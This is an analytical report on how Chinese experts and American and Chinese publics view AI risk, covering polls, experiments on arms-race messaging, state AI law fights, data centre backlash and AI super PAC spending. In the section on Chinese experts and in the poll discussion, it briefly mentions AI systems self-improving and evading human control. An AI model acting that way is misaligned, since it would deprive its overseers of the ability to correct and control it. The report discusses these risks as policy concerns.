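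University centres influence policymakers less directly. Their scholars write for the press and meet foreign counterparts, and Concordia AI says their views help shape the domestic debate but don't represent policy. Some have unusually prominent platforms. After the Shanghai conference, People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance. Officials sometimes hear from foreign scientists too, including Geoffrey Hinton, who discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials in July 2025.

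### Where Chinese experts disagree

Xue takes loss of control more seriously than the regulators Graylin heard about. In the interview, which Pekingnology (2026) translated, he divided AI risks into misuse, loss of control and disruption of society. He said loss of control was the most concerning, and thought it had already begun to emerge. If AI came to improve itself without human engineers, he said, nobody could know how capable it might become, and he called this "a stage that must be avoided". Amodei and the laboratory employees who signed the July statement fear much the same thing. Unlike them, Xue was confident that his own government would act in time, because he believed China quickly passes rules when a problem appears.

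The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published a similar warning on 13 May 2026. Its essay argued that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It cited Anthropic's Mythos, whose announcement had alarmed the US Treasury in April, as evidence that managing AI had become a global problem.

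Others think the danger is remote. Before Mythos appeared, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Faster progress could therefore raise that ranking. Chinese developers seem even less interested in the risk. Graylin found that they generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, which they already considered burdensome. They also thought of AGI as a system just "smart enough to do human work", which gives them less reason to fear that it will take over.

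Experts who want to work with Washington disagree about where to begin. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collected several proposals from around the time of Trump's visit:

- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and favours narrow steps, such as a channel for reporting incidents.
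- Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would start from the existing understanding that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. He wants to extend it to other nuclear powers and add detailed procedures.
- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington wrote alone.

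Cai also sees the two countries' pursuit of a lead in AI as a security dilemma that they can escape only by adopting shared guardrails.

### Surveys of Chinese students and citizens

*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. These are China's two leading universities, and many of their graduates go on to influential careers.

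| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80 percent agreed, 7 percent disagreed |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85 percent agreed, 6 percent disagreed |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35 percent agreed, 43 percent disagreed |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17 percent were worried, 64 percent were not |
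| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 26 percent agreed, 61 percent disagreed |

The students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked only the risks of AI, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The two rankings are compatible, because a student can think AI is unlikely to cause extinction and still consider extinction the worst thing it might do.

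Students took part through online forums open only to members of their university, and gave their WeChat account names to be paid. Students who know that the state can read WeChat may hesitate to criticise government policy. Corvino and Li point out that the strong support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matches the answers the government wants. Optimism about AI is also official policy, so the 80 percent figure may be biased in the same way. However, many students named surveillance as their chief worry, which suggests that at least some of them answered freely.

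Corvino and Li cite two earlier surveys that found similar attitudes. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 78 percent of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the drawbacks, the highest share in any country polled. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, found that 27 percent of its Chinese respondents supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 91 percent wanted mandatory ethics and safety rules for large models that serve the public. Respondents in all these surveys liked AI, and those asked about rules wanted the government to supervise it without stopping it.

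These results predate DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025 and long predate Mythos, so they are not a reliable guide to Chinese opinion in late 2026. Xue said in July 2026 that China was still among the countries most positive about AI. He attributed this to Europeans and Americans remembering how painful earlier industrial revolutions were, while the technologies of those revolutions reached China only after they had matured.

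### Whether Beijing is racing for superintelligence

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, from factories and hospitals to government offices, rather than build AGI. He said the national "AI Plus" programme exists to spread AI in this way. He rejected the assumption, held by many American officials, that China is trying to build superintelligence first. He later described Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they are convinced that AI is important but not that one decisive breakthrough lies ahead.

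Spending on AI fits his account. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, argued in June 2026 that the country's advantage had never been in building the largest model, and that the winners would be the firms that install AI in factories. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* adds that China declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after Washington allowed their sale, and its host argues that a government racing to AGI at any cost would take every chip it could get.

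The evidence for a race includes Xi's remarks at the April 2025 Politburo session, where he stressed the importance of achieving superiority in AI (CSET, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025). David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, debated the question with Chan in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Hass, Chan and Edelman, 2026). He agreed that "race" was too simple a word and that Beijing was mainly pursuing applications, but he thought racing was "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, where politicians often use the idea of a race to justify policies they already want.

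Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to achieve AGI, and DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Cai objects to a simple contrast between American research and Chinese application. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she said that valuing application "does not mean abandoning frontier innovation" and that the two countries' approaches were converging. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. Such limits could mean that officials see those models as strategic assets, but they could also reflect worries about misuse. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to close their models, so either they did not know of the plan or it was narrower than the reports suggested.

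Much of this evidence fits both readings. Chan compares China's effort to make its own advanced chips to the Manhattan Project, but factories and hospitals need chips too. Beijing may have refused the H20 because it is in no hurry, or because it wants to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers ahead of a longer contest. Chinese laboratories still train their best models largely on foreign chips, which they use through partners abroad, and they want more. This shortage is the biggest obstacle to telling the two readings apart, because a country that cannot get enough chips to lead at the frontier would emphasise deployment whether or not it wanted superintelligence.

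The case that Beijing currently puts deployment first is still stronger, because it rests on budgets, national programmes and how officials talk to their subordinates. The case that Beijing is racing to superintelligence relies heavily on the word "superiority", which could just as well mean better robots and cheaper models. But Beijing's present priorities are a poor guide to what it would do if it had plenty of chips, or if its leaders became convinced that AI was about to start improving itself.

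### How Chinese commentators read American warnings

Some Chinese writers accept American warnings as sincere, or at least as describing a danger China shares. Just before Trump's visit in May, People's Daily listed "increasingly apparent" AI safety risks beside climate change as a common challenge. Xiao (2026) worried in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that treating AI only as a contest would waste one of the few remaining chances for the two countries to cooperate.

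Others see American companies' warnings about AI as a sales pitch. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the figures Anthropic used in its June proposal to show how fast AI was advancing would also impress investors. Five days after the proposal, the company released a more powerful model. The Fudan analysis borrowed many of its arguments from Americans, including David Sacks and Sam Altman, who had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Disputes among American companies thus give Chinese readers reasons to doubt all of them. The analysis also argued that a pause would be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missile silos but cannot easily see whether a laboratory has stopped training a model.

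The most suspicious view is that Washington talks about safety to hold China back. Global Times, a newspaper under People's Daily, wrote in July that Chinese models had given the United States good reason to panic. It argued that Washington could no longer eliminate China as a competitor and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible. Asia Times (2026) also quoted the columnist Chen Xia, who predicted that the September talks would produce "toothless risk management clauses" and said Washington wanted global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. Xi made a milder version of this complaint in his Shanghai speech, urging countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

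American hawks also suspect Beijing of using talks to gain an advantage. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) told Chinese readers that some experts in Washington believe China uses AI talks to buy time while it catches up. An offer of talks alone cannot prove the sceptics on either side wrong. It also described a more moderate American camp that wants to keep AI away from terrorists and criminals, which showed readers that Washington is divided.

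A single expert can combine suspicion with support for cooperation. In August Cai described nearly a decade of American restrictions under three administrations, all based on the belief that China was the main rival in AI. In the same interview she proposed that the two countries work together on testing models and protecting hospitals and power grids from AI attacks, and that they notify each other of accidents. She looked for areas where trust mattered less because neither country would have to reveal its most sensitive technology.

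Export controls do the most to undermine American warnings about AI risk. Several people told Graylin that if the United States cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more chips, since developers who are short of computing power are likely to test their models less thoroughly. This argument is convenient for companies that want the chips, and those companies could use them to build stronger models instead of testing existing ones. The people Graylin met were willing to cooperate on safety, but they doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

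## What the public thinks about AI risk and about beating a rival

Surveys have found the Chinese public optimistic about AI, while Americans are warier. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Of these, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said too quickly. The interviews began on the day Xi met Trump in the Oval Office and twelve days after Amodei called for a slowdown, so people had been hearing a lot about AI.

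About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with countries such as China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition highly, but the parties barely differed on human control. Respondents rated each goal separately, so the survey didn't measure which goal they would give up for another.

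Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. People who trust neither party on AI are less likely to adopt the opinions of party leaders, so those leaders may have less influence on public opinion about AI than about older issues.

Fewer than half of Americans feel strongly about their country leading the world in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, found that 43 percent considered American leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent of little or no importance. It mattered more to Republicans (54 percent) than to Democrats (34 percent), and more to people aged 65 and over (56 percent) than to those under 30 (26 percent).

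Pew also asked which country was more advanced, and 36 percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said they were about equal and 33 percent were not sure. Trump has refused to slow down because he wants to keep America's lead over China, but only about one American in eight thinks America is ahead. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, found a smaller gap in China's favour in 2018. Each respondent rated one country's AI research against that of other industrialised countries. Forty-five percent of those asked about China called its research above average, compared with 36 percent of those asked about the United States.

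### Wanting to lead and wanting rules

Polls on the race with China seem to contradict each other. In spring 2025 the research institute RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it was for their country to be the world leader in AI. Seventy-two percent answered 6 or higher, and 37 percent answered 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concluded that the public appeared to agree that winning the race "should be a top national priority".

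A year later, Swartz (2026) reported nearly the opposite in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Change Research, the polling company where Swartz works, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result, and more Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. In March, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) had described another poll with similar results.

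Public opinion may have changed over the year, but the questions differ enough to account for the different results without such a change. Gallup put both kinds of question to the same people in a 2025 survey, which helps explain the results. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

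| Poll and sponsor | What people were asked | What the choice would cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025; its own income and philanthropic gifts | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | Nothing | 72 percent answered 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026; its own research | How important is it for the US to lead in developing AI? | Nothing | 43 percent said extremely or very |
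| Jones, March 2026; Human Artistry Campaign | Apparently separate questions on guardrails and on leading China | Nothing | Guardrails were more popular |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025; Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project | Keep safety rules, or develop AI as fast as possible? | Slower development or fewer rules | 80 percent chose rules, 9 percent speed |
| Swartz, April 2026; Change Research | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead? | Possibly the lead over China | A majority chose stricter rules |

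RAND's respondents could call leadership in AI vital without having to choose between it and other goals. Someone who rated it 10 out of 10 might have rated safety testing 10 as well, so RAND's figures cannot show that leading is a top priority. RAND's result also looks stronger than Pew's partly because the surveys used different scales. Including those who answered "somewhat important", 77 percent of Pew's respondents attached some importance to leading, close to RAND's 72 percent.

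At least 59 percent of Gallup's respondents wanted both the lead and the rules, because groups of 79 and 80 percent of the same sample must overlap by at least that much. Change Research found the same combination in a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters. A majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, and a majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive. Most Americans would therefore like their country to lead, but more choose rules than the lead when a pollster makes them choose between the two.

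The Human Artistry Campaign's poll is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. It found that more people support guardrails than care about leading China, which does not show that people would accept second place in order to have guardrails. The campaign is also a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens, and its report called the issue "vote-moving". The Gallup result deserves more weight because its co-sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, exists to keep the United States ahead in technologies such as AI and would not obviously have wanted that result.

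Even the forced-choice questions leave out much of what a government would have to weigh. Change Research's question raised the possibility of losing the lead, but a voter could take that to mean anything from Chinese models scoring slightly better on tests to Chinese military dominance of the world. A voter who thinks China is already ahead, as a third of Pew's respondents did, would see no lead to lose by choosing rules. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules without saying which ones, so some respondents may have been supporting rules that do not exist.

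### How wording changes the answers

A poll of 2,000 registered voters in May 2024 shows how much a reminder of China can matter. McLaughlin & Associates, a Republican polling firm, ran it with Gingrich 360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. The pollsters first asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limited its development. They then suggested that slowing down could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader in AI, and asked whether Chinese leadership or rapid development at home was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Forty-three percent said Chinese leadership and 36 percent said rapid development. The pollsters next asked whether the Party would keep an agreement to limit AI, which 74 percent doubted, and then repeated their first question.

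After respondents heard about China, support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent, and support for speed rose from 19 to 33 percent. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) says that 14 percent of Americans changed their opinion, but 14 points is the net rise in support for speed, and some people may have moved the other way. No comparison group answered the question twice without hearing about China in between, so some people may have changed their answer simply because the pollsters asked again.

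The shift is still large enough to explain why politicians who oppose regulation talk about China so often. But the questions in between presented only one side of the argument, and even after them, respondents favored limits by 17 points. America's New Majority Project acknowledged that rapid development remained a minority position.

Groups that favour regulation can word questions to their advantage too. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 78 percent preferred mandatory safety standards and 8 percent preferred no regulation. The poll described the standards as preventing disasters, including AI-made bioweapons and AI that evades human control, and the alternative as leaving all responsibility with users. Few people would choose sole responsibility for such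 disasters, so the 70-point gap is weak evidence of how they would judge a real bill that had drawbacks.

In a more useful comparison, the same poll changed only the alternative to banning a local data centre. 57 percent of voters wanted the ban when the alternative was letting the centre open with no AI-specific rules, but 38 percent did when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. A newspaper could accurately report that most voters would ban the data centre or that most would not, depending on which question it cited.

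Answers to questions about more powerful AI vary in the same way. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it. But when the choice was between safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, 21 percent chose the ban. In late October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a result in between, with more than half of voters opposed to companies building superintelligent AI. The 82 percent figure is probably inflated, because people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them. Some people in both majorities may also accept companies building such AI once safety rules are in place.

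The wording of a poll question even affects which age group seems most worried. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. But the Associated Press found that people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI development than people over 60. Young people might be excited about what AI can do and still want it to develop more slowly, perhaps because they are looking for their first jobs.

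The AI Policy Institute found support of 59 to 78 percent on all eight of its questions about federal oversight. Majority support for rules is therefore well established, including in polls run by conservatives and by people who want America to lead, though the size of the majority depends mostly on the question asked.

### The 2018 experiment on arms-race messages

An experiment can measure a message's effect better than asking people twice, because it randomly assigns who hears the message. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report such an experiment on AI and China in *Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov in June 2018, years before most people had used a chatbot.

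Everyone read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles:

- a nationalist article, quoting a senior security official, which argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China
- an article quoting Elon Musk, which warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
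- an article with the same warning and a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

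On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was -0.05, so a person's view on military investment barely predicted their view on cooperation. The later polls show the same pattern, with people wanting both a lead in AI and rules for it.

Most of the articles had little effect. The exception was one about the danger of an arms race that quoted Musk, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, according to the Center for the Governance of AI. It had no clear effect on support for cooperation with China.

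It is hard to know how far to trust the Musk result. The Hawking article gave the same warning of war but had no comparable effect, so either the messenger or some detail of the wording mattered, or the result was partly chance. Musk has since become a partisan figure and the head of an AI company, so the same words from him might have a different effect now. The experiment also cannot show how long the effect lasted, because people answered right after reading.

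### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

A newer study covers both countries. In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Someone looking for a flat might say that location, size and rent are all very important, but her choices between many pairs of flats show how much each feature counts when she can't have everything.

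Lundgren and Tallberg's packages were proposals for regulating AI that varied in three ways: whether they aimed to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. For example, a respondent might compare safety rules written by their own government with international rules written by companies to promote innovation. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

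The researchers measured each feature's effect by how often people chose proposals that had it, averaged over all the other features. A result of 50 percent would mean that the feature made no difference. Across all seven countries, people chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or roughly 56 percent of the time versus 44 percent. In about two-fifths of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, which narrows the gap. The figures imply that when the aims differed, the safety proposal won about 60 percent of the time. This preference is clear but much smaller than the 78 to 8 split that the AI Policy Institute found when it asked people to choose between standards and no rules at all.

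Americans and Chinese differed from most other respondents on whether AI rules should be national or international. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Respondents as a whole were keenest on international rules for military AI, but Chinese respondents strongly favoured national rules there too, and Americans again had no clear preference. The danger of an arms race is greatest in military AI, and neither public favoured international rules for it.

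Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that these preferences reflect each country's competitive position, as opinion on trade and the environment often does. Brazilians have little to lose from international rules because Brazil is unlikely to lead in AI, while American and Chinese citizens might expect such rules to hold back their own countries' firms. This explanation is plausible, but seven countries are too few to test it. Chinese respondents may also have felt safer choosing rules made by their own government.

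On the other two features, Americans and Chinese had more in common. Both preferred governments to technology firms for writing the rules, and this preference was strongest in China. Americans clearly put safety ahead of innovation. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the difference was small enough that it could have been chance. The US government at the time relied on companies to regulate themselves, contrary to American respondents' preference.

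In the same study, people who saw AI as a risk preferred safety to innovation much more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity. But perceived risk was much less closely related to whether they wanted national or international rules. That preference was more closely tied to whether they already believed that countries should solve global problems together, even at some cost to their sovereignty. Because these results compare different people, they can't show how becoming more worried about AI changes a person's views, but they give no sign that it would make an American an internationalist.

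The proposals also did not name the countries taking part, so an American who chose international rules may have been thinking of allies such as Britain or Japan. Gallup's survey suggests that many would have been. In it, 42 percent wanted the United States to develop its AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with its closest allies and 14 percent alone.

### Elite and ordinary respondents

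Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker, and its preference for government over company authority was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether rules should be national or international.

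If officials resemble the elite group, they will be less inclined than voters to slow AI development for safety. That would fit the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security practitioners, who split almost evenly between speed and safety. But the elite group consisted of well-paid managers and professionals, most of whom have no more say over AI policy than anyone else.

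Another weakness of the comparison is that some of the gap between elite and ordinary respondents may be a gap between countries. Lundgren and Tallberg pooled all seven countries, and high earners with advanced education were much more common in the Indian and Chinese samples than in the American, British or German ones. Forty-eight percent of the Indian sample had high incomes by national standards, compared with 13 percent of the American sample. The preference for safety was also weakest in India and China. The researchers had not planned the comparison in advance and describe it as exploratory.

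### Perceived risk and support for military AI

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) predicted that fear of AI would make people oppose its military use, and publicly registered this prediction before collecting their data. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for them in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to operating a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

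Contrary to the prediction, people who saw more risk in AI supported its military use slightly more. Each additional point of perceived risk, on a seven-point scale, went with a tenth of a point more support. These were broad risks, including unemployment, manipulation of voters, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence. The link held even for the fully autonomous lethal system, which was the least popular use in every country. The link with perceived benefits was much stronger, at nearly half a point more support for each additional point. People who were more willing to use military force in general were also more supportive.

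Jungherr and colleagues offer two main explanations. One is the security dilemma. A person who thinks AI is dangerously powerful, and expects other states to use it, may want her own country's army to have it. The other is salience. Someone who rates both the risks and the benefits of AI highly may simply think it is important, and therefore that armies should have it. The survey was not an experiment, so it can't show that fear caused the support.

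A 2018 Brookings Institution survey, cited by the Center for the Governance of AI, provides some outside evidence for the security dilemma. Americans were divided over AI for warfare, but support was higher if adversaries were developing it. However, other results from the nine countries fit this explanation badly. If fear of rivals were behind the pattern, people who distrusted China should have been more supportive of military AI, at least in the United States and Taiwan, but trust in China made no clear difference in any country. Distrust of Russia did go with greater support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, so rivalry seems to matter where people feel an immediate threat.

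Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to almost everything. Respondents who agreed that AI was risky tended to rate its military uses highly, but so did those who expressed confidence in international rules, another result Jungherr and colleagues had not expected. Their analysis accounted for several attitudes together, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all of it. The results suggest that people who fear AI do not reliably oppose its military use, but the association is too small to safely conclude that frightening people about AI makes them want to arm.

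### Whether a worried public favours cooperation

People who worry about AI may not want to cooperate with a rival country, though advocates of an international agreement often assume that public worry helps their cause. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries could agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. It cites expert statements, government actions and opinion polls to conclude that people increasingly expect uncontrolled AI to be harmful, which gives countries more room to cooperate. It concedes that greater concern does not necessarily change policy, but that is a separate problem from whether worried people support cooperation.

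People who worry about AI are clearly more likely to support safety rules at home, but worry is much less closely linked to support for cooperation with other countries. In the conjoint study, risk perceptions had little effect on support for international rules. In the 2018 experiment, a warning about war reduced support for military investment but did not raise support for working with China. Large majorities of the voters polled by the AI Policy Institute favored safety, but the same voters also backed export controls on AI software and hardware, including 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats. Chinese experts cite such controls as a reason to doubt that Washington cares about safety.

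Distrust of Beijing is probably one reason. In 2024, three-quarters of American voters expected Beijing to cheat on a joint slowdown. A voter who expects this can reject a slowdown even if she thinks AI is the greatest danger in the world. More alarming news about AI would not make her trust Beijing, and might make cheating seem even more dangerous.

On the other hand, the polls do not show that the public insists on racing. Americans were indifferent between national and international rules rather than opposed to international ones. In 2018 they leaned towards cooperating with China even if it meant giving up some American advantages, and saw a 48 percent chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI systems share human values. In 2026 most voters chose stricter rules over a possible lead. A president who wanted an agreement would have to persuade people that China would keep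 it, but would not face a public determined to win whatever the consequences.

Polls that ask people to choose between safety and beating China also leave out the option that supporters of an agreement propose, in which both countries accept the same limits and inspectors check that they comply. A better poll would include that option. It could also vary how reliable the inspections are, as in a conjoint experiment, to measure how much of the opposition to an agreement comes from distrust and how much from a desire to stay ahead.

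## How public opinion reaches government decisions

Most Americans tell pollsters they want stricter AI rules, yet at the end of 2026 the federal government's main programs for checking new models were still voluntary. Public opinion changes policy only through a series of steps, and the process can fail at any of them.

First, people have to care enough about an issue to vote or campaign on it. In surveys used in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 people in each of five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. The researchers also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers take extinction seriously and want to mobilise the public, so they had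 no obvious reason to want the result about extinction.

Voters who care about AI can vote on the issue only if the candidates disagree about it. If both candidates in a race promise to restrain AI companies, a worried voter has no reason to prefer either. Voters also have to settle dozens of issues with one choice. Between elections, most of the pressure on legislators comes from organised groups, and a few companies with billions at stake can exert more of it than a large public that cares a little. Their money pays for advertising, and it can also frighten politicians who have seen such spending hurt a colleague.

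Officials act on what they think voters want, and they can be wrong. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018) that candidates for American state legislatures, in both parties, thought their constituents were much more conservative than they were.

### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American developers and help China. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, as did child safety groups and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

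That vote makes the ban look less popular among senators than it was. Ted Cruz, its main supporter, voted to remove it once he knew he would lose. He had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws that protect children and performers. Blackburn withdrew from the deal after critics called the exemptions too weak, and the ban failed.

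Public opinion probably gave the ban's opponents a good argument rather than forcing the result. Few voters were following the bill, and governors had their own powers to defend. But opponents could ask senators how they would explain the ban to parents, and supporters had no equally simple reply.

Republicans failed again in late 2025, when they tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill. Trump had urged them on, warning that without a single federal standard China would "easily catch us in the AI race". On 11 December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law that would override many of those laws but exempt state rules on child safety and most of those on data centres, two of the subjects that most upset voters. It included no such exemption for state laws on testing powerful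 models.

### Data centres

Opposition to data centres has had more effect than opposition to AI in general, partly because residents can fight a particular building at a council meeting. By July 2026, local opponents had blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Brookings described these disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life.

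Politicians noticed the backlash against data centres early. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, saw a first sign of its political effect in the Democratic victories of November 2025 in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. Between January and early September 2026, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres, and both parties attacked the centres, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had welcomed Google's data centres in 2025. By autumn 2026 his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, was accusing him of "backpedaling", PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported. By contrast, Trump responded to the backlash by defending the industry, Levy (2026) reported in August in *Data center controversies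 have transformed midterms*.

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). These results are the clearest evidence that people acted on their views, because a voter on a ballot measure decides only one question. They are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because the measures were in only 10 states and campaigners are most likely to organise a vote where opposition is already strong. The voters' main concerns were energy bills, land use and the economic impact of AI, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026).

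### The rival AI-funded committees

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, mostly through two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

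Leading the Future copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish its opponents and reward its friends. The first big target of Leading the Future was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. The two networks spent at least $21 million on his primary, out of $50.7 million on all primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

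Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, gives the spending and results for the closest races:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: more than $8.1 million against Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre committee: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost, 46.7 to 51.1 percent |
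| Montana 1st District, House | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th District, House | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won, 51.5 to 46.4 percent |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won, 50.3 to 43.7 percent |

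Leading the Future could call the New York primary a victory, but the winner, Micah Lasher, did not oppose regulation and had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews used the money against her opponent, Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline".

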